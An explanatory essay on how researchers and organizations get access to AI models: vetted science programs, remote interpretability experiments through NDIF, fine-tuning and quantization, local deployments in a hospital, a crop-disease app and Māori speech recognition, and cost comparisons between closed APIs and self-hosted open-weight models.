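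The newest version, GPT-6 Rosalind, came out on October 30. OpenAI approves organizations rather than individual scientists. Only an approved organization's authorized staff may use the model, and only for internal research, which appears to rule out building a public tool on it. Organizations without sponsorship pay for access, and the earlier GPT-Rosalind cost two and a half times as much as GPT-6 Sol.

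OpenAI handles computer security in a similar way. Approved defenders can use its general models through a program called Daybreak Blue. Those who pass a separate review for Daybreak Red can use models trained for tasks such as breaking into systems with the owner's permission.

Anthropic has been stricter with biologists. Its Claude Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development because the answers could also help someone do harm. When Anthropic expanded its science programs in August, researchers in biology and chemistry could use only its Opus-class models. The company was working with the US government on a program to let life scientists use its stronger Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants.

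These programs are close to what Shevlane had in mind, since the developer controls who uses which capabilities and for what purpose. They are also a fairly good argument for structured access, because a developer that considers a model too dangerous to offer to everyone is very unlikely to publish the weights. Without vetted access, biologists who want to use that model would have no access at all.

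But a biologist can download a weaker open-weight model without anyone's approval. Whether vetted access is worth the trouble depends on how much better the specialist model is at the biologist's task and on how many legitimate researchers fail the vetting. An independent scientist, for instance, has no organization for OpenAI to approve.

### Studying the model itself

Nearly all of this access helps people who use a model as a tool for science. A biologist who asks GPT-Rosalind to suggest a drug target will check the suggestion in the laboratory and doesn't need to know how the model reached it. Researchers who study the model itself often need to know how it reaches its answers, but these programs offer them little beyond what a paying customer gets.

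When OpenAI announced its free accounts in July, Axios criticized the program for serving mathematics and the sciences in general without giving AI researchers the weights or training data they had been asking for. OpenAI and Anthropic say that withholding the weights prevents misuse. Researchers reply that limited access makes it harder to evaluate models independently, reproduce results and study safety.

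The Researcher Access Program differs in that OpenAI set it up for research on AI. But several of the topics it invites require more access than the credits provide. One is interpretability, where OpenAI asks how its models work "mechanistically" and whether researchers can extract knowledge hidden inside them. Collin Burns and colleagues extracted such knowledge by searching a model's activations, which OpenAI's API doesn't show. OpenAI also asks how a model's weaknesses relate to its training data, but it keeps that data secret.

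A grant holder could study these questions with an open-weight model, but OpenAI's credits wouldn't pay for that. The credits suit the program's other topics much better. A researcher can test whether typing errors change a model's answers, or whether it treats groups of people fairly, by sending it many prompts.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI exempts grant holders from its usage rules. Some safety research requires trying to make a model misbehave, and Anthropic warns that it will still enforce its rules against accounts used for this research. OpenAI lets researchers appeal if they believe it suspended them by mistake.

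The companies' argument about misuse is a reasonable one for not giving the weights to thousands of academics, but a weaker one for withholding everything else. A developer could publish more about how it trained a model, or run approved experiments on its own machines, without releasing the weights. Bucknall and Trager's proposed research API would have provided some of this, but none of the programs does.

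### What free access has produced

The best data on the free accounts come from *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji 2026), OpenAI's own study of more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 participants in the ChatGPT program. All three authors work for OpenAI, and two also hold university posts.

Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists looking for a new direction often asked ChatGPT to suggest what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and had ChatGPT refine or evaluate it. During research tasks, they followed up on about a third of its answers on average, for example to ask for a correction. They followed up more often when the request called for more expertise.

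In a survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Participants also estimated that the same work, at the same quality, would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, according to EconoTimes.

These results show that scientists use the accounts and think they save time, but not that their research has increased or improved. The participants had applied for free access to ChatGPT, so they were probably more enthusiastic about it than most of their colleagues. OpenAI did not compare them with a similar group working without AI, and people may misjudge how long a task would have taken without it. Even if the estimate is right, faster reading and writing may not lead to many more discoveries in a field where laboratory experiments take most of the time.

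OpenAI could get much better evidence of how much the free seats matter by comparing the papers that winners and losers of its August lottery publish over the next few years. Chance decided which eligible applicants received the first 10,000 seats, so the two groups should have been similar on average before the program began. Some losers will have bought a subscription or joined later, which would make the effect look smaller, but standard methods can adjust for that. Future rounds won't offer the same opportunity, since early applicants may differ from late ones.

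Some individual projects have also succeeded. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro helped three theoretical computer scientists, Barna Saha, Yinzhan Xu and Christopher Ye, prove new limits on how fast a computer can solve certain geometry problems. The three checked and improved the proof themselves. At the Florida Museum of Natural History, Arthur Porto's team turns photographs of specimens into searchable databases. These are real benefits, and other scientists can check a proof or a database without access to the model. However, they are weak evidence of what the grants achieve. The proof used a model from before the program began, and the three researchers might well have paid for a subscription.

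There is less evidence for Anthropic's program. The company describes how scientists use Claude and gives an approximate number of supported projects. It mentions progress on the Riemann zeta function and work on protein design as examples of the research it wants to fund, but does not credit them to earlier grants. Neither company has published a count of the papers that resulted from its API credits.

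### Public computing and publicly funded models

Governments can help researchers run open models by providing computing power, though they can't give them the weights of closed ones. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Researchers and teachers at American institutions apply to it for time on government supercomputers and for cloud services and other resources that companies contribute. Britain's AI Research Resource includes the supercomputers Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The European Union is building "AI factories" around its public supercomputers to serve researchers and companies, especially startups.

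Government programs address a shortage of computing power, while developers' programs address a shortage of access to models. A recipient of public computing time can choose any open-weight model, keep the same version for years and inspect whatever part of it the experiment requires. But the recipient also has to do the engineering, which can be a serious obstacle with a large model. Government programs don't guarantee equal access either, since the most research-intensive American universities have used most of the time on public computers.

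Developer and government programs sometimes overlap. OpenAI is working with the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission to bring its models to national laboratories and universities. The program is public, but OpenAI keeps the weights, so AI researchers face the same limits as they do under the company's own grants.

Switzerland has gone further and paid for a model. In September 2025 two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training data, the code and snapshots from earlier in training. Anyone can download the model without applying, and researchers can study things they couldn't with the weights alone, such as whether the training data included test questions.

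Apertus is also small enough for many laboratories to run. At two bytes per parameter, the larger version's weights are 140 gigabytes, so they fit on two 80-gigabyte GPUs with a little room left for computation. Apertus is a good choice for studying how training shapes a language model, but it is much weaker than the leading closed models, which makes it a poor choice for studying abilities that only the strongest models have.

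### Remote experiments inside a model

Even with public hardware, few researchers have the time or skill to set up a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project at Northeastern University with funding from the National Science Foundation, keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared GPUs, and researchers send it experiments to run inside those models. They write the experiments with NNsight, a free extension of PyTorch, the programming library that most AI researchers use.

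In *NNsight and NDIF*, which describes the system and the problem it addresses, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) recorded the largest open-weight model in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns about 25%, although much better open models were available by then. The team suspects that engineering and hardware constraints kept researchers from using them, since a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to hold its weights.

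A researcher could use NDIF to find where a model represents the country a question is about. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, "The capital of New Zealand is" and "The capital of Australia is", and replaces the activations at one layer of the second run with those from the first. If the answer to the second prompt changes from "Canberra" to "Wellington", the copied activations carried information about the country.

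1. The researcher writes the experiment in Python, much as for a model on a laptop, and marks the results to send back. Here these might be only the probabilities of "Canberra" and "Wellington".
2. NNsight doesn't run the instructions yet. It records them as an "intervention graph", which lists each operation and where it connects to the model.
3. NNsight turns the graph into a text file and sends it to NDIF. The weights stay on NDIF's machines.
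4. NDIF passes the file to the GPUs that hold the chosen model. A model as large as Llama 3.1 405B is split across many of them. Each group of GPUs receives the whole graph but handles only its own share of the weights.
5. The GPUs run the model and carry out the researcher's operations between the model's own steps.
6. NDIF gathers the marked results, and the researcher's computer downloads them.

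The graph has a simple mathematical form. The model's own computation consists of a set of values V and a set of operations A, joined by arrows that show which values go into and come out of each operation. The experiment adds its own values V′ and operations A′. Two sets of arrows connect the experiment to the model:

getters ⊆ V × A′  setters ⊆ V′ × A

A getter takes a value from the model and feeds it to one of the experiment's operations. In the example, it reads the activations from the New Zealand run. A setter feeds a value from the experiment into one of the model's operations, and here it puts those activations into the Australian run. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so an experiment can't use a value from a late layer to change the earlier layers that produced it.

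In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 the prompt "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one layer to a high value, which reversed the meaning of the model's answer. The change took three lines of code with NNsight, and they needed only one more setting to run the experiment on NDIF instead of locally. Researchers can also calculate gradients, alter weights and run training loops this way.

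On an ordinary supercomputer, each researcher reserves machines and loads a separate copy of the model, which wastes a lot of time and memory when the model is very large. NDIF lets many people run experiments on one shared copy. Petals, an earlier system, also shares a model, by spreading it over volunteers' computers, but researchers who want to change the model's activations have to receive them over the internet and then send them back. NDIF instead sends the experiment's instructions to the model, because they are much smaller than the activations.

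The graph also makes experiments easier to repeat. A researcher can publish the graph as a file, and another team can run the same operations on the same model without rebuilding the first team's setup.

NDIF is good evidence for Shevlane's suggestion that a developer could let outsiders experiment on a model's internals without giving them the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues present NDIF partly as an answer to Bucknall and Trager's call for deeper access. They report what the system can do and how fast it runs, which doesn't establish how much new research such a service would lead to.

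A closed developer that wanted to protect its model would also have to limit the results it returned, perhaps to the final answer or a few summary statistics. NDIF can return any internal value a researcher asks for because its models are already public. Limited results would be enough for the experiment with the two capitals, which needs only two probabilities, but not for exploratory work, in which researchers look through large numbers of activations because they don't yet know what they are looking for.

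The company would also have to reveal something about the model's design. In the Llama example, the code specifies the layer, the component within it and the three neurons to change, so the researcher has to know how the model is built. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees expected developers to object to revealing this. A developer could use vague labels such as "middle layers" to avoid revealing the design, but researchers would then be unable to run the more precise experiments.

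## Adapting a model and running it locally

Most people who adapt a model want it to do a particular job better, such as sorting a hospital's radiology reports by type of bleeding, rather than to study its internals. Some methods of adapting a model work through any API, while others require a copy of the weights.

### Ways to adapt a model

The hospital could start by describing its categories in the prompt, perhaps with a few labeled reports as examples. It could also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents, such as the hospital's coding manual, and adds relevant passages to each prompt. An ordinary API is enough for both methods because neither changes the model's weights.

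Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Full fine-tuning updates all of them, which takes far more memory than running the model. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the training program also stores each weight's gradient and several other values. A model with 70 billion weights would need about 1,120 gigabytes.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs much less. It leaves the original weights alone and trains two small matrices, B and A, for each chosen block of weights W. The model then uses the sum

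W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, B and A contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. A variant called QLoRA saves more memory by storing the original weights at lower precision during training.

The trained matrices, called an adapter, are so small that a host can keep one copy of the model and switch adapters between requests. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, with separate adapters for customer support, technical writing and structured output. The developer of a closed model could also serve its customers' adapters this way, but customers couldn't take them elsewhere.

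Continued pretraining uses a large body of ordinary text instead of labeled examples. Xu and colleagues give the example of Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 further on mathematical text. Specialist text doesn't always help much. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune* (Meher, 2026) compares two small models at sorting terrorist incidents by type of attack. One had been pretrained on text about armed conflict, and the other was a newer general model that Meher had only fine-tuned for the task. The conflict model was right 79.3% of the time and the general model 75.5%, with most of the gap in rare types of attack that made up less than 2% of incidents. The models also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the specialist text.

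Merging combines the weights of models tuned from the same base model, often by averaging. A hospital might merge a model tuned on radiology reports with one tuned on medical German, without further training.

| Method | What the user supplies | What changes | Could an API offer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions and perhaps a few examples | The prompt | Yes |
| Retrieval | A collection of documents | The prompt | Yes |
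| API fine-tuning | Training examples | A private copy of the model or an adapter, which the developer keeps | Yes, though OpenAI is closing its service |
| LoRA | Training examples | A small adapter | Yes, but the user might not receive the adapter |
| Full fine-tuning | Training examples and much more memory | All the weights | In principle, with a full copy of the model for each customer |
| Continued pretraining | A large body of text | Most or all of the weights | In principle |
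| Compression | A target size or precision | The number or precision of the weights | The developer can compress its model, but the user can't run it elsewhere |
| Merging | Two or more related models | The weights, which the method combines | Only for models the developer holds |

### Compressing a 70-billion-parameter model

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each, which is why the larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters, takes up 140 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight, it would take up

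70 billion × 4/8 bytes = 35 gigabytes

This kind of compression, called quantization, rounds each weight to one of a few levels. Four bits can represent only 16 levels, so the software divides the weights into small groups and stores a scale for each group. With a scale of 0.1, for instance, it stores a weight of 0.234 as 2 and treats it as 0.2 when the model runs. An 8-bit scale for every 16 weights adds half a bit per weight and brings the total to 39.4 gigabytes.

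At 4 bits, the Apertus weights would fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU instead of two, or across two 24-gigabyte consumer cards. Running the model takes additional memory, which grows with the length of the text and the number of users.

Rounding makes models slightly worse. Knoop and Holtmann report that one 4-bit format lowered quality by 2% to 4%, while producing 1.6 times the output and using 41% less energy. But they picked formats partly because the accuracy loss stayed within about that range, so the loss could be larger for other models and tasks.

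### Adapted open models against prompted closed ones

On narrow tasks, a small adapted model can beat a much larger closed one. In *A Small Model Asks Better*, IBM researchers He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) tested whether models can tell when a question is too ambiguous to answer, as when a user who has just heard about two credit cards asks about the rewards of "this credit card". They trained a LoRA adapter for a 3-billion-parameter Granite model on 3,509 examples. On 383 test questions, the adapted model was right 96.6% of the time, up from 64.8% before training. GPT-4o scored 79.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.1%, both working from written instructions.

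The two closed models made opposite mistakes. GPT-4o missed more than half of the ambiguous questions. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 93.3% of them, but it also flagged about half of the clear questions chosen because they looked ambiguous. How often an assistant should ask for clarification is partly a matter of convention, and the adapted model had been trained on thousands of examples of the testers' convention. An adapter for a similar Granite model also beat the prompted models on questions about banking and telecommunications, which were not in its training data, so the advantage did not come only from memorizing the subject matter.

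In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues adapted Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to classify brain bleeds in head-scan reports as acute, subacute, chronic or mixed. They had GPT-4o label 2,000 real reports and trained Gemma on those labels. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Training raised Gemma's average F1 across the four categories from 0.667 to 0.845, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.850. They estimate that the training would fit on a single 24-gigabyte consumer GPU.

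The test used only 100 reports, including five subacute and six chronic cases, so it could easily have missed a real difference between the models. The method also depended on a closed model, but only to label the training reports, which the team had stripped of identifying details. When GPT-4o wrote artificial reports instead, training on them did not improve Gemma.

In *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (2026), Qwen 2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters also matched or beat GPT-4.1 at questioning patients before they see a doctor, after training on about 3,000 dialogues. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), an adapted local model beat frontier models, including GPT-5, by 15 to 20 percentage points on the main test and by 7.4 points on real data. The task had 51 fixed subcategories,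 and GPT-5 sometimes made up new ones. An API feature that restricts answers to a list of permitted names might have removed some of the local model's advantage.

In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026), a closed model outperformed a trained open model at identifying which of four mental-health forums a Reddit post came from. On posts from the anxiety forum, Claude Sonnet 5 reached an F1 of 0.846 with no training on the task. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 9,997 posts reached 0.812, slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.806.

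Huynh and Pham then found a weakness in the adapted model. About 69% of the anxiety posts contained "anxiety" or a related word. When they deleted the names of the conditions from all the posts, Qwen's F1 fell to 0.559, while GPT-5.6 Luna's fell only to 0.720. They did not run this test on Claude. Qwen had apparently learned to rely on the word "anxiety", which would make it a poor screening tool for people who don't yet realize they have anxiety.

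In *When Rubrics Change* (2026), GPT-5 also graded critical-thinking essays more accurately than the best adapted version of Llama 3.1 8B (53.2% compared with 47.0%), though their F1 scores were closer (0.450 and 0.431). The adapted model performed about as well as the smaller GPT-5 mini.

Adaptation seems to help most when a task has fixed categories or local rules that are hard to put into a prompt. These studies are weaker evidence for open weights than for adaptation, because they compare an adapted open model with an unadapted closed one. Fine-tuning GPT-5 on the same examples might have produced an even better result. Researchers who propose an adapted model also have some reason to publish the tasks on which it wins. Closed models stronger than GPT-5 and open models stronger than Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 have since come out.

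### A hospital's own server

Accuracy may matter less than where the data goes. Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) report in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* that hospitals in many countries don't let staff use outside language-model services with clinical data. Their hospital in Bonn runs an open-weight model on a server in its data center and has approved it for patient records that still contain names and other identifying details.

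For a trial in July 2025, the team used DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At 8 bits per weight, it would have needed 671 gigabytes of memory, more than the 640 gigabytes on the server's eight GPUs, so they ran a compressed version. Over one week, 22 radiologists tried it on ten kinds of task. They gave its translations of reports a median quality score of 9.5 out of 10, but its draft conclusions only 6. Three of the 16 who asked it for conclusions reported errors that could have harmed a patient if left uncorrected.

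The trial shows that a hospital can run a large model itself, but it had no closed model for comparison, so it doesn't show whether staff get better answers that way. Local hosting also takes work. A local server can still leak data through software flaws or a wrong setting, so the team blocked outgoing connections and monitored the system for breaches. The data protection officer limited the storage of chats to 30 days, and staff had to complete a course before they could log in. The hospital now offers the system as an official service to more than 10,000 employees.

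Running a model locally can also avoid network delays, which matter for an instrument or vehicle that has to react in a fraction of a second. But a large model can be slow wherever it runs. The Bonn server typically took about three seconds to start answering, so controlling such devices usually requires a much smaller model.

### Crop diagnosis without a connection

PlantVillage Nuru is a free phone app that identifies diseases and pests of cassava, a staple crop in much of Africa. Pennsylvania State University, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and several agricultural research centers developed it for places with little or no internet access. The user points the camera at a leaf, and a small image model on the phone marks the symptoms it detects. After the user checks several leaves, the app diagnoses the whole plant and suggests what to do. All of this works offline, in English,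 Swahili and other languages.

The developers trained the cassava model on just 2,756 leaf photographs labeled by experts. Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, tested it in East Africa, using the judgment of cassava experts as the standard. The model identified symptoms correctly 65% of the time, compared with 40% to 58% for agricultural advisers and 18% to 31% for farmers. In the field, checking six leaves per plant instead of one raised its accuracy to between 74% and 88%.

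These results are good evidence for running a model locally, but not necessarily for publishing its weights. Farmers need a working copy on their phones, but they don't need to inspect or retrain it. A closed developer could provide that copy by building a small model into an app, though a skilled user might be able to extract the weights.

### Māori speech recognition

Companies have little commercial reason to build good tools for languages with few speakers. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has built its own speech recognition model for te reo Māori, the Māori language. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how the station started with a design from Mozilla, later moved to one from Nvidia, and increased the training data from about 400 hours of audio to 5,000.

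They measured progress by the word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

The rate fell from 27% to 10%. Because both the design and the data changed, we can't tell how much each contributed.

One new version had a lower error rate but handled the local dialect worse. Many speakers in the region pronounce "wh" as "h", and earlier versions had still spelled the words correctly. The new one sometimes turned "whakamua" (forward) into the meaningless "haka mua". The team suspected that 930 hours of added English audio had strengthened the link between the sound and the letter "h". They held back the release and fixed the problem by adding about 90 hours of Māori speech with more regional variety and over 500 hours of artificial recordings that switched between languages.

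Customers of a commercial API could have reported the fault, but they couldn't have traced it to the training data or stopped the release. Te Taka Keegan, whose University of Waikato project created a synthetic Māori voice, also considers dialect-specific tools essential, according to *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori led sovereign AI* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026).

Te Hiku benefited from tools that others had published, but it chose structured access for its own service. The station offers speech recognition through its own API, which requires an access token, according to NZILBB's *Papa Reo*, the documentation for a program that connects to it. Te Hiku's experience therefore doesn't show that a community should publish its weights.

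Adapting a general open model can also go badly. In *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a University of Waikato report, researchers tried to make several small language models work in Māori on local computers. A version of Llama 2 they trained partly on machine-translated text sometimes repeated one word over and over. T5 dropped the marks over long vowels and wrote "tngata" instead of "tāngata" (people). Yet OpenAI's open-weight speech model, Whisper, transcribed Māori so well that they saw no need to adapt it. Newer open models may write better Māori than the ones they tested. The report also says that some AI models are already highly proficient in Māori, and raises concerns about what this means for Māori control over the language. A community may therefore have to choose between better text from a company's model and more control over a model of its own.

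### What contracts can replace

Supporters of structured access can reply that many of these users don't need their own copy of a model. In a private cloud deployment, a closed model runs in an isolated environment reserved for one customer. A no-retention contract forbids the provider from storing prompts and answers, and regional hosting keeps the data in a given country or group of countries. Clinical notes can go to an outside service if the institution's reviewers, the contract and the law allow it, as *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) explains.

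Many organizations are probably better off using a cloud-hosted model than running one locally. *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) cites research that found local models can improve privacy and speed but take more computing power and more work to operate. A small clinic without security staff may be less able to protect a server than a large cloud company.

A contract gives the customer a promise and a legal remedy if the provider breaks it, but a server with no outside connection can prevent many leaks. Knoop and Holtmann note that even renting dedicated GPUs from a cloud company gives only limited guarantees of privacy. If an organization's rules forbid data from leaving the building, better contract terms won't help unless the rules change.

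Contracts for remote access can't help a farmer who has no signal, and they limit customers to the training methods the provider offers. A provider could add continued pretraining or merging to its API, but a team that invents a new method would still have to persuade the provider to support it.

Structured access does not fully protect customers from losing a model. A provider can promise longer notice or sell dedicated capacity after a model's general retirement, but it may eventually stop running the model. A hospital that used the model on its radiology reports would then have to test a replacement on them, with radiologists checking the answers again. If the hospital had downloaded the weights, it could keep using the version it had tested for as long as it could maintain the hardware and software.

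## What closed APIs and open-weight models cost

Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, but running it costs money. A user can pay a closed model's developer for each token, pay a hosting company for each token of an open model, or run an open model on rented or purchased hardware. Per-token bills grow with use, while a rented machine costs the same even when idle. The cheapest choice therefore depends heavily on how much the user runs the model.

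### The same job at three volumes

GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Luna costs a twentieth as much. Many users buy open models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to developers and hosts. Open models there cost an average of $0.28 per million input tokens and $1.62 per million output tokens in November 2026, according to SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), which condenses a post by the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If a company used a model to answer customer messages, with 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens per request, a thousand requests would cost about $3.58 with Sol, $0.18 with Luna and $0.56 with an open model at those average prices.

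*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured how fast a self-hosted Llama 3.1 8B, at 8 bits per weight, could run on a rented H100 GPU. The GPU cost $6.98 an hour, or $5,095 for a 730-hour month.

| Monthly bill | 1 million requests | 10 million requests | 50 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $3,584 | $35,840 | $179,200 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $179 | $1,792 | $8,960 |
| Hosted open model at the average price | $558 | $5,581 | $27,904 |
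| Llama 3.1 8B on one rented GPU | $5,095 | $5,095 | $5,095 |

At a million requests a month, the rented GPU runs at about 1% of its capacity and costs more than any of the APIs. At 50 million, it is the cheapest option if the requests arrive fairly evenly, at about 19 a second. GPT-6 Luna, a closed model, costs less than the average hosted open model at every volume.

The four options differ in capability. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024 and may not answer the messages well enough, however low its price.

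### How busy the machine is

The cost of self-hosting on a rented machine is

cost per million output tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 / output tokens produced per hour

At full speed, Patil's GPU produced 8,155 tokens a second, or 29.4 million an hour, which works out at $0.238 per million. This is the naive cost, because it assumes that the machine never waits for work. If the machine produces only a fraction U of its maximum, the cost is

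$0.238 / U

A GPU that is 5% busy costs $4.76 per million output tokens. Below about 2.4%, it costs more than an API that charges $10 per million. The GPU costs $167.52 a day, which would buy 16.75 million output tokens from that API, so it is cheaper only if it generates more than that each day.

The API also charges for input, whereas the GPU's rent already covers it. With two input tokens for every output token, GPT-6 Sol costs $10 + 2 × $2 = $14 per million output tokens, so the GPU needs to be only 1.7% busy to match that price. The average hosted open model costs $2.18 on the same basis, which the GPU matches when it is 11% busy. Counting input charges therefore makes the APIs look more expensive on this measure, although Patil writes that it would make them look cheaper.

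These thresholds are on the low side because the $6.98 is half the price of a two-GPU machine. A company that doesn't need the second GPU pays twice as much and needs twice the traffic.

Patil also measured the cost at different levels of traffic. At one request a second, Llama cost $7.60 per million output tokens, about 32 times the naive figure. At 25 requests a second it cost $0.337, the lowest cost Patil measured for this model with 99% of replies beginning within 0.3 seconds and then continuing at a reasonable pace. At higher request rates, some users had to wait too long.

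Hosted open models are cheap in large part because a host combines the traffic of many customers, which keeps its machines busier. A company with little traffic usually benefits more from open weights by paying a host than by running the model itself.

Competition also holds down hosts' prices. DeepSeek-V3 had 16 hosts on OpenRouter in 2025, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. DeepSeek still raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on August 16, 2026, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in an open model's list price. Customers who objected could look for another host of the same model, while a closed developer's customers would have to change models.

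### How long a purchase takes to pay back

For purchased hardware, the break-even time is

months = purchase price / (monthly API bill avoided − monthly running cost)

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, estimated that running Kimi K2 takes 16 A100 GPUs costing $240,000. They put the output at 506.9 million tokens a month. At an API price of $10 per million, the cluster replaces $5,069 of spending a month and pays for itself in

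$240,000 / $5,069 = 47 months

This calculation leaves out electricity and staff. Electricity adds less than two months to the payback period at the price Pan and colleagues used. Staff matter far more, since about $4,900 a month of an employee's time would cancel the whole saving. The $240,000 covers only the GPUs. Solaiman and colleagues likewise estimate that the GPUs needed to run Llama 3.1 405B at 8 bits cost at least $200,000, excluding servers.

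The payback time is sensitive to how many hours the cluster runs. Pan and colleagues write that it runs 160 hours a month, but 506.9 million tokens at their speed of 800 a second takes 176 hours. With 160 hours, the payback time becomes 52 months. If the company had enough work to run the cluster day and night, the payback time would be about 11 months, excluding electricity costs.

Falling API prices could mean the purchase never pays off. Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or 8.7% a month. If the $5,069 monthly bill shrank at that rate, the cluster would replace only about $58,000 of API spending in total, however long it ran. This assumes the company keeps switching to the cheapest API of equal quality, which many companies don't do.

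### Why break-even studies disagree

Knoop and Holtmann, who tested open models on consumer GPUs, found much shorter payback times than 47 months.

| | Patil | Pan and colleagues | Knoop and Holtmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One or two rented H100s | Purchased GPUs costing $2,000 to $240,000 | Purchased GPUs costing $500 to $4,000 |
| Amount of work | 1 to 200 requests a second | As much as the hardware can do in working hours | 30 million tokens a day |
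| Running costs | Included in the rent | Electricity | Electricity |
| Staff | Not included | Not included | Not included |
| Break-even point | Under 1 request a second for Llama, 1.5 to 2 for the larger Mixtral, against a $12 API | 0.3 to 69.3 months | 1 to 585 days |

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about ordinary use. Knoop and Holtmann call 30 million tokens a day moderate for a small team, but that is 900 million a month, 18 times the level Pan and colleagues describe as extremely high. At one million tokens a day, Knoop and Holtmann's $2,000 card would take about 24 years to pay for itself against GPT-5 nano.

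Pan and colleagues recommend small models to businesses that process fewer than 10 million tokens a month, and say the hardware can pay for itself within three months. But they calculated that payback period for 95 to 127 million tokens a month. At 10 million, a $2,000 card that replaces GPT-5 takes about 28 months to pay for itself.

Hardware prices explain much of the rest. Spread over two years, Knoop and Holtmann's $2,000 card costs $2.74 a day, plus about a dollar for electricity. Patil's rented GPU costs $167.52 a day. The consumer card still produced up to 6,894 tokens a second from a Qwen model of similar size, though with shorter prompts and more heavily compressed weights. It can therefore pay off at 30 million tokens a day, about 5% of its peak output.

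The $2,000 doesn't include the rest of the computer, and a card with 32 gigabytes of memory can't hold a large model. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that ran on one GPU scored 23 points below the leading model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that ran on a single server scored 10 points below.

How quickly hardware pays for itself can depend even more on which API it replaces than on the hardware itself. Pan and colleagues' $240,000 cluster pays for itself in 69.3 months if it replaces GPT-5, but in 8.7 months if it replaces Claude 4 Opus, which cost far more. Knoop and Holtmann's $2,000 card takes 292 days against GPT-5 nano, 59 against GPT-5 mini and four against Claude Opus 4.5. They consider nano and mini the comparable models, so the four-day figure applies only to a company that was paying for a much stronger model than it needed.

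The studies also assume different mixes of input and output tokens. Pan and colleagues assume that two-thirds of tokens are output, which gives GPT-5 an average price of $7.08 per million. But Nagle and Yue (2025) note in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that input tokens tend to far outnumber output tokens on OpenRouter. With ten input tokens for each output token, GPT-5's average price would be $2.05 per million. Self-hosting would also get cheaper per token, because a model processes input faster than it generates output, so the payback time wouldn't rise in proportion to the fall in GPT-5's price.

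The three break-even calculations leave out the API discounts for large batches and repeated input. An agent that rereads the same instructions at every step can therefore cost far less than it would at list prices. Self-hosters can also reuse earlier computation, but in Patil's tests this lowered costs by only 20% to 22% at full load and by almost nothing at light load.

Cost comparisons that leave out staff make self-hosting look cheaper than it is, especially for small organizations. In a survey of 1,411 developers reported by Mozilla, 27% named infrastructure costs as a challenge with open models, 24% named maintenance and 23% named deployment. Developers who had stopped using open models mentioned cost about as often as those still using them, but complained more about operating the models.

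### Cost per completed task

Prices per token can mislead even when the bills are accurate, because a cheaper model may write more tokens or fail more often. If users can recognize a failure and try again, and each attempt is equally likely to succeed, then

cost per completed task = (token cost per attempt + cost of checking) / share of attempts that succeed

In a hypothetical task where only output tokens are counted, a closed model priced at $10 per million tokens uses 2,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, so a completed task costs 2.2 cents on average. An open model priced at $1.62 per million uses 5,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, so a completed task costs 1.4 cents. The open model's tokens are 84% cheaper, but a completed task is only 39% cheaper.

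If an employee earning $18 an hour spends ten seconds checking each attempt, that adds 5 cents per attempt. The closed model then costs 7.8 cents per completed task and the open model 9.7 cents. With an automatic check, such as running a program's tests, the open model stays cheaper.

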